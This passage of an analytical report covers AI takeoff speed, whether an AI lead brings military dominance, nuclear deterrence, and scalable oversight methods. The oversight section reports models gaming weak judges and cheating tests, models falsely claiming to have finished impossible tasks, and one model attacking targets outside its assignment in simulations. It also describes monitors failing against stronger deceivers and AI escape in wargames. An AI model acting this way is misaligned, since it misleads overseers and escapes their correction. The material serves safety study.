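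Still, Anthropic's acceleration was larger than some close observers expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also saw no evidence that a major bottleneck would arise in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

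### Diminishing returns and the precedent of mathematics

Noahpinion summarises the case against an imminent explosion. In September, Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. He expects each gain in capability to produce a smaller speedup and to need exponentially more money and compute. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. METR's later findings contradict him on acceleration for at least one company, but not necessarily on his other points. Naam looked at real research tasks, while Anthropic's index consists of easily scored tests, so its scores could rise quickly while research remained hard to automate.

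Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it takes more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is compatible with METR's findings, because a company whose budget grows fast enough can speed up even as each improvement becomes more expensive. If budgets stopped growing, progress would slow unless AI made research cheaper at least as fast as ideas became harder to find.

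The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's progress in AI research will resemble its progress in mathematics, where it went from unreliable arithmetic to a claimed solution of a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. In his view, both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring areas, and both let AI practise on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that an AI researcher who works at ten times human speed, without nights or weekends off, would do about 50 times as much in a week as a person. Such researchers could also build tens of thousands of times more practice environments for training the next models.

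The comparison's weakness is that software can verify a formal proof without an experiment, while a researcher with an idea for a better model has to train something to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes little compute, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. If most ideas had to wait for compute, having fifty times as many would speed up progress by much less than fifty times.

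### Whether an explosion is necessary

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that this debate may matter less than people think. AI went from failing at addition to doing research mathematics in about three years, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. If steady progress continues, he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within fairly few years without an explosion. People living through the change might be unable to distinguish it from one.

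The table of doublings partly supports him, since an accelerating path and a steady one look almost the same for the first year. Later, they differ in how much time people have to react. With steady four-month doublings, going from a 20% to an 80% success rate on a task always takes about 16 months, which is long enough for some workers to retrain, while seven weeks is too short. His example also comes from mathematics, and progress may not be as fast in work that is harder to check.

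Steady progress also depends on rapidly growing inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, with increased spending accounting for a factor of 2.5. If limits on power or capital caused spending to level off, that growth would drop to about 4.5-fold, and it could drop further because better algorithms have depended on ever larger experiments. Without stronger feedback from AI's own research, the trend Smith extrapolates might slow before AI became vastly superhuman.

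## When a lead in AI becomes military or political dominance

A company slightly ahead in AI wins more customers, and a state slightly ahead may get somewhat better weapons, but neither controls its rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to make complete world domination possible. Whoever has such an advantage might not use it. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not try to conquer the world. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* attributes this to ethical, political and normative constraints.

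A lead in AI becomes military or political dominance only if its holder can turn it into better weapons, cyber operations, industry or persuasion before rivals copy the AI or attack. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead, and each side needs 18 months to turn a new AI into working weapons. The leader will be the only one with those weapons for 12 months, but its rivals will have had 18 months' warning. If they steal the AI after three months, the leader will be the only one with the weapons for just three months.

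### How speed changes the size of a lead

If AI capability doubles every T months, a leader who is L months ahead has $2^{L/T}$ times the capability of its rival.

| Doubling time | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4× | 2.8× |
| 4 months | 2× | 8× |
| 2 months | 4× | 64× |
| 1 month | 16× | 4,096× |

If performance on METR's measure doubled every month, a four-month lead would be a 16-fold lead. That is the difference between usually failing at a task and usually succeeding, so the lead would matter a great deal. But the table assumes that the lead stays the same number of months as progress speeds up, which may not be true.

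In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to conquer the world. He guessed, for example, that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the whole world of 1910. If AI made history run 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. He put the chance that a single AI project would gain such an advantage at 30% or more, even if progress was gradual.

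No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, partly because England failed to stop its inventions from leaking abroad. Kokotajlo thought that an AI company could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and that spies would not become 10 to 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

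He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the leader is one doubling, or four months, ahead. If shared research then speeds both sides up to one doubling a month, the leader is still only twice as capable, and its rival is only one month behind. But if each side's speed depends only on its own discoveries, the rival speeds up four months after the leader does, and the leader's advantage grows to 16-fold.

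Kokotajlo compares the second case to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Shared research shortens the gap in time, like a wind that pushes both cars. A small lead is therefore most likely to become overwhelming if AI speeds up research mainly inside the leading company. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research would probably get a decisive advantage.

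Kokotajlo also quotes Paul Christiano, whose forecast of gradual progress he had been answering. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could take over that government from within, for example by lobbying with the help of AI.

The length of the whole transition matters too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe three views of it. AI might take years to go from human level to far beyond, with visible effects along the way. It might take only months or weeks, inside laboratories where outsiders can't see it. Or bottlenecks might hold it back for a decade or more, even after AI can do all the research. A one-year lead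 would cover the entire transition on the second view but at most a tenth of it on the third. The review doesn't choose between them. (Language models drafted most of its text, which researchers then checked and revised.)

### Numbers in place of ability

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could defeat humanity without being much more capable than a person. He concluded from estimates of the compute needed to train and run a human-level AI that the owner of the first such system could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

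The number of copies depends on training taking vastly more compute than running. If an AI needs a lot of compute to think through each problem at a human level, its owner can run far fewer copies. Large teams also waste effort. Toby Ord has estimated how output grows with team size. Nobody has tested whether his estimate holds for people and AI at this scale, but if it did, 100 million copies would produce about 60 to 330 times as much as 20,000 equally skilled people.

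Such a group could meet the DeepMind definition of ASI if it could divide up the work. Karnofsky describes his scenario as one without superintelligence because he judges each copy separately. But his argument shows that a group of AIs can be vastly superhuman even if no single AI in it is.

### Whether competition keeps the balance

Robin Hanson accepts on Overcoming Bias that a single AI far better than the others at military and security programming could upset the balance of power, but he thinks this is much less of a problem if many firms sell similar abilities. Karnofsky answers that a balance between companies won't protect people if the AI systems have different goals from humans and cooperate with one another. Hanson's point is a good one about states and companies that use AI against each other. Karnofsky has in mind a conflict between AI systems and humans, and his answer depends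 on AI systems cooperating across rival owners, which he assumes for the sake of argument.

Dominance could also come through the economy. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two views of an early lead in AGI. In the first, rivals invest and imitate, so the lead disappears sooner or later. In the second, the leader can permanently limit its rivals' ability to compete.

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 30% a year and the other by 20%. The leader has 52% of their combined output after one year and 69% after ten. If the rival's growth rate catches up after five years, the leader's share stays at 60%. How long the growth gap lasts therefore matters more than who started first. Sarma and colleagues cite Jeffrey Ding's finding that the countries that gained power in past technological revolutions were those that spread a technology widely through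 their economies, not necessarily those that invented it.

One reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that an AI controlling more than half the world's output could probably take over by ordinary military force. But even a country with a small economy can deter an attack if it has nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear deterrence

Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, which means enough of a country's weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. As long as both sides can retaliate, a first strike would be suicidal, as Nikita Lalwani explains in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Lawfare argues that whether AGI breaks this arrangement matters more than who builds AGI first.

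Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and an attack has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | almost zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

A small gain in reliability could sharply change the outcome of a first strike. An attacker that improved its chance of destroying each warhead from 90% to 99% would still probably face retaliation, while one that reached 99.9% would probably escape it. But the defender can raise the reliability the attacker needs by building more warheads. At 99.9%, the attacker's chance of destroying them all falls from 82% against 200 warheads to 14% against 2,000.

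Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large lead in AI could make a successful first strike possible. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* he defines decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every rival's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that states have so far had time to protect their weapons against each new technology, but may not have that time if AI automates military research.

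Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy are more sceptical. Armies take far longer to test a new technology and change their plans than laboratories take to invent it. A leader would also have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons believing that the AI had made no serious mistake. This is a strong objection because nobody can rehearse the whole attack, and the chances in the table aren't really independent. For example, one submarine that the attacker missed could carry many warheads.

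AI might instead spread destructive power. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to cause great harm. In the second case, everyone could be in more danger without anyone becoming dominant.

### Sabotage and the fear of losing

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects, using methods from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and the threat of this sabotage would deter the attempt. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes *Superintelligence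 Strategy*, which compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Whether a rival should sabotage the leader's AI work depends on how likely it thinks the leader is to dominate it. Suppose the rival values avoiding domination at 100, sabotage works half the time, and the rival rates the harm from retaliation at 25. It should attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 50%. If the leader spreads its work over so many sites that sabotage works only 20% of the time, the rival shouldn't attack even if domination is otherwise certain.

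Both sides could easily misjudge these numbers, particularly if the most important progress happens inside laboratories. A rival might attack a project that would never have given its owner dominance, or overlook one that would. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against critics and emphasise the need for measures that keep the standoff stable.

Belief in a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if it is wrong. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe exercises about how the American government might respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, therefore recommend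 that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead.

Fear of a shared disaster might not slow the race either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two sides that would both suffer if either one's AI caused a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 10 and the loser nothing. Coming first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, while coming second is worth −20. Both would be better off if neither deployed its AI, but each would rather be first than second. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the values fall to −192 and −200, so coming first is still better by 8.

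If the winner had to share its prize equally, the difference would disappear. Tan therefore suggests prize-sharing, along with making developers liable for the damage. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, so it is not evidence that a lead in AI brings dominance. It also starts with the race already under way. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can choose beforehand, and restraint is stable if the expected harm is greater than the advantage of being first.

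### Cyber security as a test case

Cyber security is a useful test because better software can change what attackers and defenders can do without anyone building a factory. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level in its risk framework. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier, as a precaution.

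The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's odds of success were about six times as high, equivalent to a gain of about 300 Elo points. But nobody had asked for the attack, so the difference partly reflects how often each model attempted it. The simulation also doesn't show how well the attack would have worked against a real company's defenders.

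Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws. Suppose a system has 20 flaws. The defender searches first and repairs every flaw it finds, and then the attacker searches independently.

| Share of flaws the defender finds | Share the attacker finds | Chance the attacker finds one still open |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | over 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 99% | 18% |
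| 90% | 99% | 88% |

When both sides use equally good AI, improvement helps the attacker until each side can find half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. An attacker who is slightly ahead can cancel most of the defender's gain, as the last row shows. In practice, two copies of the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. But many organisations are slow to install repairs, which helps the attacker.

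OpenAI has tried to give defenders a head start. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. It's hard to say how much defenders have gained, because prevented break-ins leave little evidence. Restricting access also weakens the balance that Hanson hopes for, since firms can't match a capability if no one will sell it to them.

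The results so far look more like faster competition than a change in kind. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but breaking into a company falls far short of controlling it, let alone controlling a state. The change would be one of kind if one side could disable its rivals' networks faster than they could restore them and, while the networks were down, take something the rivals could not get back.

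### How large current leads are

Among the leading American companies, the lead can change within weeks. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first with 53 points each on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By 29 September, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra more than doubled the score that Anthropic's best model had set less than two months before. In Epoch AI's September data, the top score on its own index rises by about 14 points a year, so a model one point behind the leader is less than a month behind.

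Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further back. SiliconANGLE reports Xiaomi's claim that the best model in its MiMo-V2.6 series scores 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of other open-weight models but nearly 12 points behind Opus 5.5. Xiaomi is Chinese, so this suggests that the gap between countries may be larger than the gap between American companies. The index doesn't rise by a fixed number of points a month, so the difference in scores can't be converted directly into a lead in months.

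If doublings take four months, a company three months ahead has about 1.7 times the capability of its rival. That could win a lot of customers, but nothing in the history Kokotajlo describes suggests it would be enough to dominate the world. If doublings took one month, the same three-month lead would mean eight times the rival's capability.

These comparisons cover only models that companies have released or let others test. The real lead could be larger, because a company may have a better model that it has kept private. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and keep their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI held back its model for a different reason, but a rival government could find it hard to distinguish caution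 from an attempt to get ahead.

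## Checking the work of a more capable system

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its internal tests found a problem. Such tests work only if the people or programs running them can recognise bad work, which is easiest when they could have done the work themselves. An accountant can check a trainee by redoing some of the trainee's sums. If 5% are wrong, redoing 60 at random will turn up at least one mistake about 95% of the time. But a larger sample won't help if the accountant can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

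Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker supervisor, either a person or an AI, check a more capable system. How much these methods have to achieve depends on the task.

### When checking is easier than doing

Software could check all 17 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to read them all. When software can check the work, the capability gap hardly matters. A vastly superhuman mathematician's proof would be no harder to trust than a student's, as long as both wrote in Lean.

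Software tests give weaker assurance because they cover only the cases that someone thought to test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which a person reviewing a single model's answer accepts it only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten checks.

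It is hard to think of such checks for strategy or long-term advice. A company that follows an AI's ten-year plan has to wait ten years for the result. Until then, its managers can judge only whether the plan sounds sensible, and even afterward they won't know how another plan would have turned out.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear success criteria, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define "bus" precisely. The dangerous tasks are those that people consistently misjudge. For much of the 19th century, for example, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea.

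Training on human approval can make this worse. Suppose a model can answer hard questions in two ways. Its careful answers are right 60% of the time, and reviewers approve 60% of them. Its persuasive answers are right only 40% of the time, but reviewers approve 80%. Training that rewards approval will favour the persuasive answers, so the approval rate will rise while accuracy falls.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

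One hope is that a strong model can learn what its supervisor wants without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

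$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues explain these results by arguing that the teacher only has to bring out what the student already knows. But the results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies supervise their models.

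The experiment may also have been easier than supervising a superhuman system. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, while nobody has written examples of superhuman work. A future model may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, and could learn to do that instead of answering correctly.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that a weak teacher's quality limits the strong student, and that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student copy the teacher's errors. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticises the strong model's answer instead of supplying its own, and the strong model then revises. This worked better than training on the weak model's answers, presumably because a critic can point out one flaw without knowing the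 whole solution.

The largest gain came from AI systems working as researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The nine copies recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the copies' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

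The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, and each attempt received a score based on the correct answers. A real supervisor would lack this help on a task beyond human ability, because nobody would have those answers. The method would still be valuable if it worked elsewhere without them, but when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

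### One adviser or two

Another approach is to help the supervisor judge better. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to believe it. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

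In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second AI argues for the opposite answer. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found much weaker results the same year when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Part of the earlier gain therefore probably came from passing on information, which is easier than helping a judge understand something too difficult for it.

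Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when debate helps a judge that can see all the information. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that the benefit would depend on the critic's ability, since a critic can't alert the judge to a mistake it doesn't see.

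People may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The participants were non-experts who answered questions about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, and the groups were arranged so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Consultancy made no significant difference. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

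The human gain is less impressive than it looks. There were only two possible answers, so people who ignored their beliefs and tossed a coin would also have improved, from 41% to 50%. Debate raised accuracy to 58%, but judges with that accuracy are still poor supervisors. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy to 65%.

Debate may be more useful in training, where a model has many chances to learn its judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed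 about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit objections to 50 to 150 words, which also limits how well the critic can explain a difficult mistake. They could see that something was wrong because the problems had known answers. Without those answers, a critic that had learned to fool the judge would have looked like a very good critic.

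### Supervision as a contest

These experiments each compare only a few models, so they can't show how supervision changes as the capability gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tries to measure this by treating supervision as a game between a Guard model that supervises and a Houdini model that tries to get past it. Each model plays both roles against other models and gets a separate Elo rating in each role. The usual Elo formula then gives the Guard's chance of winning from the two players' ratings.

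Engels and colleagues compare these ratings with each model's general ability, which they measure by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expect skill at any game to be flat at first, because the weakest models can't play it at all. They expect it to then rise in a straight line with general ability until the model plays the game as well as it can be played, and then level off.

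The table shows how often they estimate that the Guard would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two AIs have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, find the one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that someone has deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
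| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The Debate result may be the worst, although its figure looks best. A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

If a Guard and a Houdini each gain one game point for every point of general ability, each 400 points added to the Houdini's lead in general ability divides the Guard's odds of winning by ten. Supervision gets steadily less reliable, without a point at which it suddenly fails. The effect also depends on the game. In Backdoor Code, general ability raises the Houdini's rating much faster than the Guard's, so supervision gets worse as both systems improve, even if the gap between them stays at 400 points. In Debate, better judges win more often, but better debaters don't, since each one faces an equally good opponent.

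The estimates are rough. The models tested ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, so no pair was 400 points apart, and the figures in the table extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The Houdinis were also instructed to deceive, and a model that deceives without being told to may behave differently. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to write a fault that worked but no better at hiding it, so the game may exaggerate how much ability helps with deception.

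Gradual gains in AI performance can also lead to a sharp change in what people can safely delegate. If a supervisor catches 90% of bad decisions, a shop can probably let an AI handle refunds, because the shop can absorb the losses from the rest. Catching 90% isn't enough where a single bad decision would be irreversible.

### Each generation supervises the next

People might supervise a vastly superhuman system indirectly, by checking a system slightly more capable than themselves, using it to check a slightly better one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so with a 5% chance of failure at each, a chain of ten would succeed only about 60% of the time.

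Taking more steps makes each one smaller and therefore safer, but it also adds another chance to fail. If Guards and Houdinis improve equally fast with general ability, Engels and colleagues' formula for the chance that all n steps succeed is equivalent to

$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(G/n - a)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

where G is the total gap in Elo points and a is the supervisor's advantage in the game when both sides have the same general ability. The advantage is large when checking is much easier than doing. For a total gap of 1,200 points, the formula gives:

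| Number of steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 points | Advantage of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 13% | 75% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 19% | 83% |
| 12 | under 0.001% | 14% | 81% |

More steps help only if the task favours the supervisor. With no advantage, a supervisor fails half the time even against an equally capable system, so every extra step lowers the chance of success. With an advantage of 800 points, six steps reduce the chance of failure from more than half to about one in six.

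Faster AI research would bring the same cumulative risk of losing control sooner, even if each new generation of AI were no riskier. Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of control as having a half-life. If each generation brings a 5% chance of losing control permanently, the chance of still having control falls to half after about 13.5 generations. That is nearly seven years if a new generation arrives every six months, but just over two years if one arrives every two months.

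All these calculations treat the steps as independent, but one generation's mistake could affect the next, because a system with a hidden flaw would help decide whether its successor is safe.

### AI that does the safety research

The ladder will probably involve AI systems researching how to make their successors safe, and they are already good at some of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and following harmful requests. The best methods reduced all ten, and still worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

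Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the researchers each spent at most eight hours on an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also excluded the 2.4% of agent runs in which they found cheating.

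The agents succeeded because each problem came with tests that could score their attempts. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about what the tests leave out. Someone has to decide whether good scores mean that a much more capable model is safe. This is a fuzzy task, and developers can't settle the question by giving the model a chance to do serious harm and seeing what happens.

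People checking a more capable system's work also have to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose a company runs five tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if half of each test's misses come from an assumption that all five share, all five will miss it about once in ten cases. Using AI systems to do the research makes such overlaps more likely, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. These systems could also produce more studies than anyone can examine for shared assumptions.

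Bowkis and colleagues conclude that automated research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. They point out that models already misreport their work on tasks too hard for them. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. People can usually catch these errors now because they know the tasks are impossible.

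### Clever agents and their employers

People have long hired experts who know more than they do, such as doctors and lawyers. Economists call the person hiring the principal and the expert the agent, and study what happens when the agent has different goals and the principal can't see everything the agent does. The agent can then earn "agency rents", which are extra pay or other benefits that come from the principal's ignorance.

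Paul Christiano warned that AI would become very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, while people lost control over what they really wanted. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Robin Hanson replied that the warning doesn't fit what economists know about agents. Many of their models assume perfectly rational agents and still predict only modest losses for the principal. If AI becomes twice as useful, Hanson expects agency losses to roughly double, leaving people better off overall. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom would be better off with stupider advisers.

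Hanson claims that smarter agents are no worse if everything else stays equal, but supervision probably wouldn't stay equal. Suppose an agent gains 10 by cheating and loses 50 if caught. It comes out ahead by cheating only if the chance of being caught is below 20%. A clever agent will therefore behave if it is easy to watch, but may cheat if nobody understands its work. Hanson lists hidden actions and hidden information among the things that make agents harder to manage. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) similarly argues that today's AI agents are hard to monitor and may have goals that differ from their users'.

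Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature on principals and agents in 2020 and found little support in it for either view. Its models rarely include an agent who is more intelligent than the principal, rather than just better informed. Their results also depend heavily on their assumptions, and agency rents measure only part of what could go wrong. Most of the models assume that courts will enforce a contract, so they can't show what happens if the agent is powerful enough to ignore it.

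Hanson is therefore right that the literature doesn't support Christiano's fear, but it doesn't refute it either. It does suggest that the child ruler would benefit from hiring rival advisers to look for faults in each other's plans. Debate between AI systems relies on the same idea, and both methods would fail if the rivals worked together. Hanson lists easy coordination among the things that make agents harder to manage, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive their judge.

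## Whether mistakes can still be corrected

Most technologies have become safer because people studied their failures and fixed the causes. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators put the body of another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, suggesting that metal fatigue had caused the crashes. Manufacturers then changed how they built aircraft. This worked because people were still alive to investigate the crashes, and because later aircraft were similar enough to the Comet for the lesson to apply. People can make AI safe in the same way only if both conditions still hold as it becomes more capable.

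### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks neither will hold. He set out the argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. It concerns alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Its premises are:

1. At some level of ability, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that can design tiny self-copying machines and pay someone to assemble the first ones, and an AI that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself.
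2. Nobody can learn from a failure at that level, because nobody survives it.
3. Developers therefore have to train and test their methods on systems that are too weak to do this.
4. Dangerous systems will differ from the weaker ones in ways that matter. They will have new options, and problems may appear for the first time or return after an early fix seemed to have removed them.
5. Holding back only buys time. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to.

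He concludes that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", though he thinks people could solve it if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

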